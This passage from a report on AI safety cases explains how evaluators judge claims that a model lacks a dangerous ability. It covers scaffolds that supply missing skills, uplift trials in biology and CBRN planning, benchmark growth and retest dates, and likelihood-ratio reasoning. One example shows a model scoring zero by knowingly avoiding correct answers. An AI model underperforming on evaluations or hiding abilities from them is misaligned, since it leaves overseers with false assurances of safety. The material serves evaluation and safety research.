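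Experimental researchers call the broader question external validity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the definition from the methodologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell, under which a finding has external validity if the causal relationship holds when the people, settings, treatments and outcomes vary. In the power-grid example, customers replace the evaluators, a working network replaces the practice one, the full product replaces the bare model, and the outcome is a blackout instead of a score.

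An inability claim has to meet a stricter standard than the usual one for external validity. A trial of a teaching method generalises well if the average pupil elsewhere benefits about as much as the pupils in the trial. But an inability claim covers every user and set-up that its wording includes, so a few users who succeed can refute it even if the average user fails.

### What deployment can add

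Searching for the model's best performance narrows the gap between test and deployment, but some parts of a deployed system don't exist yet when evaluators run their tests. For example, after six months of use, a customer's system may have saved hundreds of notes about the layout of one company's network. Evaluators can use the eleven-component system model from *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* as a checklist of what a test left out.

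Tools and supporting software can supply most of an ability. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline around a very small language model and ran it on a program containing nine planted weaknesses. The pipeline searched the code for suspicious patterns, supplied a hand-written collection of attacks, and used a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs. It found all nine weaknesses. Without the hand-made components, the same model could not trigger any of them, although it cited the right line of code for two.

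This was one small test on a target with known flaws, and it does not show that the model had a hidden ability. A claim about the deployed system doesn't depend on whether it did, because anyone with the pipeline can find the flaws. To make a claim about uplift, however, the developer would also need to know how many flaws the other components find without the model.

A person can fill a gap in the same way. Suppose an attack has three independent steps, and the model and a network engineer succeed at them at these rates:

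| | Finding a flaw | Building an attack | Reaching the controls | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 70% | 60% | 2% | 0.8% |
| Engineer alone | 5% | 5% | 80% | 0.2% |
| Each doing their best steps | 70% | 60% | 80% | 34% |

Testing the model alone and the engineer alone would suggest that neither is dangerous, but together they succeed a third of the time. The same calculation applies to two AI agents with different strengths. Real partners may do worse, because each has to recognise when the other is right.

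An agent that works for three weeks can make more attempts than one that works for an hour, and it can learn from its failures. Calculations that treat each attempt as independent may therefore understate its chances of success.

### Harder and easier than the real task

Failing a test is stronger evidence that a model would fail the real task if the test was easier than that task. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the well-defended Zero Energy simulation are little evidence that it could not break into a carelessly run company. But if a model has good tools and plenty of time and still fails on the weakly defended network of The Last Ones, it is unlikely to get through a better-defended network of the same kind.

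Suppose that all systems unable to carry out the real attack fail a hard simulation, but 60% of able systems fail it too. An unable system is then only about 1.7 times as likely to fail as an able one (1 / 0.6). Now suppose that 90% of unable systems fail an easy simulation, but only 4% of able ones do. An unable system is then 22.5 times as likely to fail (0.9 / 0.04).

Most tests are easier than the real task in some ways and harder in others, so a single label such as "realistic" or "difficult" is not enough. Consider the task in which the model has to get from one computer to another on a practice network. A reviewer could place it on the scale by going through its conditions one at a time:

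- The practice network has three computers, while the electricity company has hundreds. This makes the test easier.
- Nobody is watching for intruders. This also makes it easier.
- The model has 30 minutes, while the attacker in the claim has three weeks. This makes the test harder.
- The model has no web search, but the product does. This makes it harder.
- The model has no plan of the network, which a customer who once worked at the company might have. This makes it harder too.

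The two easier conditions do not cancel out the three harder ones. A driver who fails a test on an empty road with the windscreen covered may still be a good driver. The developer should remove the harder conditions by giving the model web search, a network plan and as much working time as the attacker would have, then repeat the test. The remaining listed differences all make the test easier than the real attack, so a second failure would be strong evidence that the model would fail in the real attack too. If the model succeeds, the test conditions caused the original failure.

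A test for an inability claim therefore doesn't have to be fully realistic, as long as no condition is harder than in deployment. This works while the model is too weak to pass the easier test. Once it passes, the developer has to add back difficulties such as defenders and larger networks, and show that each one is as severe in the test as in deployment.

### Evidence from closer to deployment

The most direct check is for the developer to run its exercises on the full product, with the standing instructions, tools and kind of memory that customers will have, but with the safeguards off. If the product scores no better than the bare model did, the added components probably do not supply the ability. If customers can configure the product in many ways, the developer should test the most capable configuration.

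Realistic end-to-end tasks can reveal attack routes that tests of separate steps miss. For example, a system that cannot build its own attack might find a saved password and continue. But a long task gives the system more chances to fail for trivial reasons. Evaluators can use end-to-end tasks to look for unexpected routes, and shorter tests to find out why the system failed.

Field data come from the system's actual use. Suppose professional security testers have used the product in 2,000 authorised attempts to break into networks, and the developer's monitoring has detected no successes. If the attempts were independent and the monitoring would detect every success, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.15%. If it would detect only one success in four, the bound would be 0.6%. Either result would still mostly support a control claim, because the safeguards were probably on.

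Incidents can refute a claim that a system lacks an ability more easily than they can support it. A single confirmed attack in which the system supplied a skill the attackers lacked would disprove the claim. A year without one might only mean that nobody capable had tried, or that investigators had not learned which tools the attackers used. Incidents that do not involve AI can also test the assumptions behind a claim, as the CrowdStrike outage did for DeepMind's assumption that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm.

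### Trials with human participants

When the worry is misuse, a person is part of the deployed system. An uplift trial randomly assigns some people to work with an AI system and others to work without it. Random assignment should spread talent and motivation about evenly between the groups, so the researchers can attribute a large difference in results to the AI.

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues asked 527 people with little or no relevant training to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks in fictional scenarios. One group used only internet search, a second also had a model that had not yet been released, and a third wrote plans without the model and then revised them with it. Experts rated the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with.

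The experts rated the model's instructions expert-level for 69% of the chemical plans and 19% of the biological ones, but the researchers found material uplift only for radiological attacks. Expert-level instructions therefore do not necessarily lead to much better plans.

The study counted an improvement as material uplift only if it was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, equal to at least a tenth of the rating scale, and present both when the model helped write a plan and when it helped revise one. These requirements guard against false alarms, but they also make it easier for a developer to report that it found no uplift. A model that greatly improved new plans but not existing ones would not meet this definition. No one carried out the plans, so the ratings of their chances of success are expert guesses.

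*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines. Researchers following them should state exactly which population, task, AI system and period a result covers, what the comparison group had, and how large and uncertain the effect was. Claims beyond that scope need more evidence. The paper lists reasons why a result may not generalise, including participants chosen for convenience, artificial tasks, short studies, and a product whose version or settings differ from the one tested. AI may also help novices and experts to different degrees, according to the paper. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research, although most of their principles come from fields with long experience of trials.

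The guidelines set a p-value threshold of 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for novel claims that AI has an effect. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect.) This stricter threshold favours a developer who claims inability, because it makes it easier to report no effect. Equivalence testing, which the guidelines also suggest, is more suitable for inability claims. The developer decides in advance how much uplift would be acceptable, and claims inability only if the whole confidence interval is below that level.

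*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), based on a pilot, argues against this whole approach and says researchers should describe in detail how AI changes people's work instead of seeking statistical power, because regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. A safety case that supports a release decision does need one, so a description cannot replace an upper bound. But the description can show why people failed, which helps a reviewer judge whether the next group will fail too.

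### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest and longest trial of whether AI helps novices with complex biology in a physical laboratory. The trial ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques.

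The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Everyone received four hours of training in how to use language models before learning which group they were in.

Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model reverse genetics, in which scientists build a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus, and measure an amount of RNA. The researchers told them the goals but not the methods, and participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

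The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks of cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four people with AI did so, compared with five without it. The table gives the results for everyone who took part, including those who dropped out. (The percentages for the tasks other than cell culture follow from the published ratios and differences.)

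| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Ratio of success rates (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| DNA assembly | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

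None of these differences is statistically significant, but several other results suggest the AI helped somewhat. The researchers divided the last four tasks in the table into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed the step. People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. Pooling the five tasks in a statistical model gave an estimate that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome.

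Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without it (p = 0.025). This is at most suggestive, because it would not meet the guidelines' threshold of 0.005 and because leaving out people who missed sessions can undo the balance that random assignment created.

### The same generation of models on benchmarks

Novices gained far more from models of the same generation when the tasks were done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems. Some had access to models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while others had only the internet. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without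 AI and over 17% with it.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory troubleshooting, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so this comparison may favor the novices. Just ten people took the written tests, although each answered many questions.

The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On a test of molecular biology, the models alone scored 49.2%, novices using them scored 25.3%, and experts scored 32.5%. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. A person using a model can do worse or better than the model alone, and a developer cannot know which without a test.

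On one virology task, novices scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it. Both groups had received the research paper that the task was based on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this left participants to interpret the right literature rather than find it. The uplift measured in a trial therefore depends on what people without AI already have, and attackers with good sources may gain less than the trial's participants.

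Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why their results were much less striking than benchmark scores. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas novices may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Some laboratory skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are easier to learn from a demonstration. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. In the DNA task, the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

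High benchmark scores therefore did not guarantee success at the laboratory bench. But a developer claiming inability needs to know whether low scores would carry over, and the trial could not test this because its models scored well. Written questions are easier than laboratory work in an important way because nobody has to handle living cells. A model that can't troubleshoot an experiment on a screen is unlikely to be much help with a real one. Low scores could be fairly strong evidence of inability if the evaluators removed the features that make the questions artificially hard, such as requiring the model to identify every correct statement in a list of up to ten.

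### What the null result rules out

The laboratory trial makes it unlikely that access to mid-2025 models would have enabled most novices like these to complete the core tasks within eight weeks. It does not rule out that access doubled the success rate, because the confidence interval extends to 2.62. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed at least 13 for a significant result on the researchers' test.

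The trial was so imprecise because the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If AI in fact made no difference, a trial would need roughly 460 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of a 6.6% success rate.

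The result is also weak evidence about later models. GPT-5 became available to participants only two weeks before the end of the study, and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last week. Judging by the records of what went wrong, better models could remove the errors in DNA sequences even if the participants were no more skilled, but the difficulty of learning a manual skill from text may last longer. Hong and colleagues mention specialist biology software that had already reduced sequence errors by the time they published, and they caution against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

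People with more experience might also gain more, because they can spot bad answers and ask better questions. The researchers found no sign that prior biology experience changed the effect of AI on cell culture, but nearly all the participants were close to the bottom of the experience scale. People who used the models more did not succeed more often, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out an effect of practice. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though the models could have examined photographs of their work.

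These limits are common. An October 2026 assessment of this kind of evidence found no study with high external validity.

Suppose a developer cites the trial to claim that its late-2026 model could not help anyone outside a professional laboratory build a virus from its genetic sequence. The table below compares the trial with the deployment this claim covers. A new trial could keep the equipped laboratory and the ready supply of materials, because they made the task easier than it would be in deployment and so strengthen the evidence from the null result. The developer would have to change the conditions that made the task harder, starting with the model, because any one of them might explain why so few people succeeded.

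| Condition | In the trial | In the deployment the claim covers | Compared with deployment, the trial was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Leading models of mid-2025 | The developer's late-2026 model | Harder |
| Laboratory experience | No more than two weeks in the main techniques | Anything up to a trained biologist working alone | Harder |
| Practice with AI | Four hours of training, plus any earlier use | Possibly years | Harder |
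| Tools | Chatbots on a laptop or phone | Agents and specialist biology software | Harder |
| Time | 39 four-hour sessions, with no study in between | Months or years | Harder |
| Help from other people | None, though participants could read public forums | Friends, forums and paid services | Harder |
| Motivation | Hourly pay and a bonus for finishing | Possibly a strong commitment to causing harm | Probably harder |
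| Safeguards | Safety classifiers off | Off, because an inability claim has to hold without them | The same |
| Laboratory | Fully equipped and free to use | The user has to find or build one | Easier |
| Materials | In stock, on a list | The user has to obtain them without arousing suspicion | Easier |
| Tasks | Separate, and some of them simplified | One continuous project | Easier |

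## How large a margin is needed and how long a finding lasts

A model that solves 14 of the 40 power-grid exercises is below the threshold of 15, but few reviewers would rely on a gap of one exercise. An inability claim needs a margin of safety, which is the distance between the best performance observed and the level judged dangerous. The margin must cover whatever the tests may have missed, such as a scaffold nobody tried or help that only customers can give the model. If the claim is meant to last, the margin must also cover later improvements.

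Clymer and colleagues think an inability argument is conservative only if this margin is large. They consider GPT-2, an early and weak language model, unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they generally find it hard to rule out that new scaffolds will make a released system dangerous. The margin shrinks as models improve, and better testing can measure it but not widen it.

### Setting the pass mark below the danger level

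The simplest way to build in a margin is to set a pass mark below the dangerous level. The pass mark is the highest score at which the developer will still claim that the model lacks the ability. In the power-grid example, the model solved 11 of 40 exercises after a thorough search for its best performance. The Wilson interval for that score extends to about 17, so chance could account for the whole gap between the model and the apprentices.

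Suppose the developer's earlier models solved up to 5 more exercises with tools that appeared after their release. To allow for both problems, the developer can add 5 to the upper end of the interval for each possible score. A score of 4 gives 9.2 + 5 = 14.2, just below the threshold, while a score of 5 gives 15.4. The pass mark should therefore be 4, and the model that solved 11 is far above it. Adding the two allowances is cautious, because the model is unlikely both to have been very unlucky in the tests and to gain the full 5 exercises later. But the sum doesn't account for new models or for differences between the tests and deployment.

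### Easier tasks as early warnings

A developer can also measure the margin in difficulty. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing the system on parts of the dangerous task and on easier versions of it. The margin is the gap between the hardest version the system can do and the real attack. For the power-grid claim, the easier versions might range from a practice network with a password left in a labelled file to a well-defended company network. An early-warning threshold is a level of ability, well below the dangerous one, at which the developer has agreed to act, for example by testing more often or preparing safeguards.

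Easier tasks are useful because scores on hard ones can stay near zero while models improve. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents 240 real freelance projects, such as floor plans and animated advertisements, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the first agents tested completed almost none of the projects. But when reviewers compared pairs of AI results, newer models consistently did better than older ones, and a count of completed projects would not have shown most of that progress.

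It can be hard to know which tasks are easier for an AI system. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that success rates on the index do not fall as projects take people longer. Models finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. Evaluators should therefore rank warning tasks by how often models of different strengths pass them. If they rank tasks by human effort, a model might manage the dangerous task before it passes the supposedly easier one.

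### How quickly low scores have risen

When the Remote Labor Index appeared in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of its projects. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% that November in Anthropic's published comparison.

The test set-ups improved along with the models. Agents in the original tests could spend up to $30 on each project. For its July results, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, with up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise the work. The scores therefore don't show how much of the gain came from better models and how much from better set-ups. This matters little for an inability claim, since an attacker can benefit from both.

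Scores rose even faster on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* later reported a score of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version.

The revision accounts for part of the last jump. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the organisation corrected 12 of the problems and removed 7. Even if all 19 had been impossible to answer correctly, GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 correct answers would have given it a score of about 62% on the other 29, and the rise to 97.6% would still be large. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems used for scoring, but GPT-5.4 Pro scored lower on those 28 (25%) than on the other 20 (55%), so prior access does not seem to explain that model's score.

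These rates are a serious problem for a claim that covers successor models. The best score on the Remote Labor Index doubled roughly every three months, although Hinchcliffe cautions that a score with a maximum may not keep doubling. At that rate, a claim meant to last six months needs a current score no higher than a quarter of the dangerous level, and a one-year claim needs a sixteenth. With a threshold of 15 exercises, a sixteenth is less than one exercise. A suite of 40 exercises is too small to support the one-year claim even if the model scores zero, because the Wilson interval for 0 out of 40 extends to about 3.5 exercises.

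Dangerous abilities may improve more slowly than abilities in freelance work and mathematics, which companies try hard to improve. Progress also varies between benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, observes that Fable 5.2 barely improved on Claude Opus 5.5 on some benchmarks but scored nearly twice as high on the Remote Labor Index. A developer should therefore estimate the growth rate from tests close to the dangerous ability. For cyberattacks, such tests give little reason to expect slower growth, since leading models have already outpaced the AI Security Institute's estimated trend.

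### New models, better tools and changed deployments

A new model should trigger a retest even if the developer presents it as a minor update. Fable 5.2 completed 2.6 times as many freelance projects as Fable 5 had about four months earlier. Further training of an existing model should trigger one too. Clymer and colleagues describe a system that cannot help develop a biological weapon when evaluators test it, but then learns from hundreds of conversations with biology professors and works out steps it did not know before.

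Better tools can make a finding out of date even if the model hasn't changed. A new scaffold, for example, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 13% to 95%. A developer that retests only when it releases a model would miss such improvements. It should also retest when someone publishes a scaffold that clearly outperforms the one in its tests, or when prices fall enough for the actor described in the claim to afford many more attempts. If anyone can download the model's weights, a retest comes too late to withdraw them, so the initial margin has to cover every later tool.

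A developer changes the deployment when it lets customers train the model, connects it to new tools or publishes its weights. The old scores are still accurate, but only for the system as it was tested. Removing safeguards does not weaken an inability claim, because the claim never relied on them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two products are the same underlying model and that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. A sound finding of inability for one would also apply to the other if customers could use both with the same tools.

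The developer should also recheck its grader against human ratings for each new model. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it to match human ratings of four earlier models. On two newer models, the judge gave success rates 2.9 and 2.3 times as high as human raters did.

Some changes will go unnoticed, so a claim also needs an expiry date. Clymer and colleagues propose that a safety case cover a fixed period of deployment, which the developer can extend only after a new assessment.

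### The chance of missing a crossing

Retesting helps only if the tests are likely to reveal that a system has crossed the threshold. Bova and colleagues estimate this chance with a theoretical model in which all dangers lie on a single scale. The main quantities are the system's true level y, the highest level the tests detect ŷ, the danger threshold y*, and the sensitivity r(u), which is the rate at which the tests detect an ability at level u if the system has it. The probability that the tests detect nothing above a level x is:

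P(ŷ ≤ x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral taken from x to y

If the sensitivity is a constant k, this becomes exp(−k(y − x)). In the paper's illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. With a sensitivity of 0.5 at every level, a system that rises to 10 escapes detection with probability exp(−0.5 × 5), or about 8%. When the tests detect the crossing, they do so about 1.5 levels late on average. Making the tests four times as sensitive cuts the delay to about half a level.

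The developer is much more likely to miss the crossing if it has few tests for the more dangerous levels. Suppose the sensitivity is 0.5 up to level 6 but only 0.1 beyond it. The chance of missing the crossing is then exp(−0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 4), or about 41%. If the threshold is in the poorly tested range, at level 8 for example, the chance is about 82%.

The same formula shows how far below the dangerous level to set an early warning. To have a 95% chance of a warning by the time the system becomes dangerous, the gap must be about 3/k levels, where k is the sensitivity. A sensitivity of 2 requires a gap of 1.5 levels, but a sensitivity of 0.5 requires 6, which is impossible if the dangerous level is 5. A developer therefore cannot always make up for weak tests by lowering the threshold.

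Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the testing budget between dangers near the system's current level and more severe ones. A developer who tests only near the current level falls further behind as systems improve, and one who tests only at the danger threshold won't see a system approaching it. They also warn that people working to a deadline may dismiss early signs of danger as false positives. Developers therefore have good reason to commit in advance to what they will do when a system reaches the warning level.

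The percentages are illustrations, not estimates for any real test suite. Bova and colleagues assume that tests never produce false positives, and found it hard to infer how sensitive published evaluations are. Real dangers also may not fit on a single scale.

### Calculating a retest date

A developer can estimate when to retest from the current score, the threshold and an assumed growth rate. Because a success rate cannot exceed 100%, it is better to assume that the odds of success, p/(1 − p), double at a steady rate than that the success rate itself does. The number of months until a system reaches the threshold is then:

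t = D × log₂(odds at the threshold / odds now)

D is the number of months the odds take to double. Suppose the developer finishes testing a smaller model on 1 December 2026, and the model solves 4 of the 40 exercises, just meeting the pass mark. Its success rate is 10%, or odds of 0.11. The threshold of 15 exercises is a success rate of 37.5%, or odds of 0.60, so the odds have to double 2.43 times to reach it.

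On the Remote Labor Index, the best score, expressed as odds, doubled about every 2.6 months between October 2025 and November 2026. If the developer's successor models improve at that rate from the measured score of 4 out of 40, they will reach the threshold in 6.3 months. But that score is compatible with a true success rate of up to 23%, and from there the odds need to double only once, which takes 2.6 months. If the developer needs a month to run the tests and act on the results, it should start testing in mid-January.

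| Odds double every | Time to threshold from the measured score | Time to threshold from the upper limit | Start the retest by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 3.6 months | 1.5 months | Mid-December 2026 |
| 2.6 months | 6.3 months | 2.6 months | Mid-January 2027 |
| 6 months | 14.6 months | 6 months | Start of May 2027 |

The fastest rate in the table is roughly that of FrontierMath Tier 4, though the revised problems make it uncertain. The slowest is an invented, more optimistic figure. The time to the threshold is proportional to the doubling time, so a developer who assumes a doubling time of six months when it is really 1.5 months will expect the finding to last four times as long as it does. With a doubling time of 2.6 months, starting from the measured score instead of the upper limit adds 3.7 months to the estimated time to the threshold.

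Progress also comes in jumps. The July update of the Remote Labor Index raised the best published score from 4.2% to 15.8%. The developer should therefore retest by the calculated date at the latest, and sooner if a new model or a much better scaffold comes out. If the claim covers only the tested model, the developer can use a slower rate based on how much its older models gained from new tools after release. The developer doesn't need a growth rate for the larger model that solved 11 exercises, because the upper limit of 17 is already past the threshold.

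## Combining the three results into a verdict

After applying all three tests to the power-grid claim, a reviewer has several separate findings. For example, the exercises may cover most of the ability and the low scores may be repeatable, but customers may be able to give the product tools that the evaluators left out. The reviewer must then judge how strongly the system's failure on the exercises supports the claim. Some safety engineers do this with confirmation theory, which measures how much a piece of evidence should raise or lower belief in a claim.

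### Comparing a claim with its opposite

Evidence can fit a claim without supporting it, because it may fit the opposite claim equally well. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives the example of a test oracle, which developers use to judge whether software has passed its tests. The oracle is claimed to be sound because it performed well on the previous version of the software. If the requirements have changed since then, that record is no evidence that the oracle is sound now, because an oracle that is wrong about the new requirements could have performed equally well on the old ones.

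One way to measure this difference comes from the codebreaking work of Alan Turing and I. J. Good in the Second World War:

weight of evidence = log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

C is the claim and E is the evidence. The top of the fraction is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and the bottom is its probability if the claim is false. The fraction is the likelihood ratio. For a failed evaluation, it becomes:

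likelihood ratio = chance that an unable system fails the suite / chance that an able system fails it

A ratio of 1 means that the failure is not evidence for or against the inability claim. A higher ratio supports the claim, and a lower one counts against it. The logarithm lets a reviewer add the weights of independent pieces of evidence instead of multiplying their ratios. In base 2, ratios of 2 and 8 have weights of 1 and 3, which add up to 4, the weight of a ratio of 16. Each extra unit of weight doubles the odds that the claim is true.

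Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) point out in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* that if the claim seems highly probable after the model fails, that may mostly reflect what the reviewer believed beforehand. Suppose a reviewer is already 90% sure that a small model cannot hack a power grid, and the model then fails a suite with a likelihood ratio of 1.85. The reviewer should now be 94% sure, but the suite contributed only four of those percentage points.

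A failure can even count against an inability claim. Suppose a model answers 40 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and gets all of them wrong. A model guessing at random would score zero only about once in 100,000 tests, but one that knew the answers could easily do so by avoiding them. The score is therefore evidence that the model has the knowledge.

### Five grades instead of a number

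*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* applies the same comparison but reports the result in words. Its five grades have no numerical boundaries, but for a failed evaluation they roughly correspond to the following:

| Grade | How often an able system would fail the suite |
|---|---|
| Strong confirmation | Rarely |
| Moderate confirmation | Sometimes, but much less often than an unable one |
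| Weak confirmation | Somewhat less often than an unable one |
| Mixed or neutral | About as often as an unable one |
| Disconfirmation | More often than an unable one |

The grades describe how strong the evidence is, not how likely the claim is to be true. A claim that was very unlikely to begin with can still be unlikely after "strong confirmation".

The reviewers avoided numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They also thought the main disagreements were about construct validity and transfer, which precise arithmetic would not settle. The two team members who did the grading found that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that the grades themselves were "not directly useful". This suggests that a reviewer should publish the reasons for each grade, since a developer can act on those.

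### A worked example with invented numbers

Numbers are still useful for showing how the three tests interact. Suppose that a system that lacks the ability fails the suite with probability 0.95. (It might occasionally pass because the exercises are easier than the real attack.) A system that has the ability when deployed could fail for any of four reasons:

- The suite misses the ability, with probability 0.2.
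- Elicitation falls short, with probability 0.2.
- Deployment supplies something that the test lacked, with probability 0.2.
- Chance intervenes, with probability 0.05.

If the causes are independent and any one of them is enough to make the system fail, an able system passes only when it avoids all four:

P(able system fails) = 1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.514

likelihood ratio = 0.95 / 0.514 = 1.85

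To get a probability, the reviewer multiplies the odds before the test by the ratio and converts the result. If the odds were even, the new odds are 1.85 to 1, so a suite that looks fairly good on every count raises the probability that the system lacks the ability from 50% to 65% (1.85 / 2.85).

| Change to the evaluation | Chance that an able system fails | Likelihood ratio | Weight (base 2) | Probability of inability, from even odds |
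|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 1.85 | 0.89 | 65% |
| Chance removed completely | 49% | 1.95 | 0.96 | 66% |
| One of the three larger causes cut to 0.05 | 42% | 2.25 | 1.17 | 69% |
| Two of them cut to 0.05 | 31% | 3.02 | 1.60 | 75% |
| All three cut to 0.05 | 19% | 5.12 | 2.36 | 84% |

More runs reduce only the effect of chance. Even unlimited runs would raise the probability by just one percentage point, because the other three causes would remain.

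The largest remaining cause of failure in an able system limits how high the ratio can go. If an able system fails 20% of the time because the suite misses its ability, the ratio cannot exceed 0.95 / 0.2, or 4.75, even if the developer eliminates every other cause. If the suite misses the ability half the time, the limit is 1.9. A developer with an excellent scaffold and a poor suite would therefore gain more from improving the suite.

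An example from software testing shows the same effect. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) model tests with an unreliable oracle, using a Bayesian belief network (a diagram of how probabilities depend on one another). In their model, a correct program passes the tests 98.53% of the time and an incorrect one 33.07% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 3. They raise the ratio to about 7.5 without adding tests, by requiring a specification that is easier to test against, which makes a sound oracle more likely. Correct programs then pass 99.45% of the time and incorrect ones 13.33%. They admit that they plucked the inputs "from the air".

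### When the causes are connected

The four causes may not be independent. The same missing tool could make the suite overlook a skill, weaken the elicitation and give the deployed product an advantage. If the causes overlap completely, they affect the same able systems, so only 20% of able systems fail and the ratio is 4.75. If no two causes occur together, 65% of able systems fail and the ratio is 1.46. Depending on the overlap, the probability of inability from even odds could therefore be anywhere from 59% to 83%.

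Overlap makes the failure stronger evidence, but it also makes the evaluation harder to improve. If the same able systems fail for three reasons, they will still fail after the developer removes one. The developer has to find what the reasons have in common, such as the missing tool.

When a developer uses several suites, overlap between them weakens the case. Two independent suites with ratios of 1.85 would give a combined ratio of 3.42, which would raise the probability that the system lacks the ability from 50% to 77%. But if both suites use the same scaffold and leave out the same tools, a capable system that failed the first will probably fail the second too, and the combined ratio will stay close to 1.85. In their 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby derive a general rule that a second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the first piece alone, but not surprising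 if the claim is true. After a run of failed tests, another failure is expected, so it adds little. A trial in which people with the model do no better than people without it might be more surprising, and so add more.

### Where the inputs come from

Nobody can look up the probability that a suite misses an ability, so the inputs are judgements. A reviewer can test how much they matter by varying them. If the probability of each of the three larger causes rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the likelihood ratio falls from 3.1 to 1.2, and the probability of inability falls from 76% to 54%. The reviewer cannot tell which figure in that range is right, but all of them are too low for a decision that requires a 95% probability of inability.

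Many practitioners distrust such calculations. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) is based on interviews with 19 of them. Thirteen had negative opinions of quantitative methods and one had a positive opinion, according to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025). Some doubted that a single number could reliably capture qualitative evidence.

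Words can mislead as well. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) note that planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure. But before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were too low, although engineers had serious concerns about how the shuttle's seals would perform in the cold. Reviewers should define any words they use to express likelihood, and should publish numerical estimates as ranges with the reasoning behind them.

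Barrett and colleagues tried to make the inputs reproducible by having language models play a panel of experts. This may help other reviewers check a result, but a panel can give the same wrong answer every time. Better information from the developer would do more to improve the estimates.

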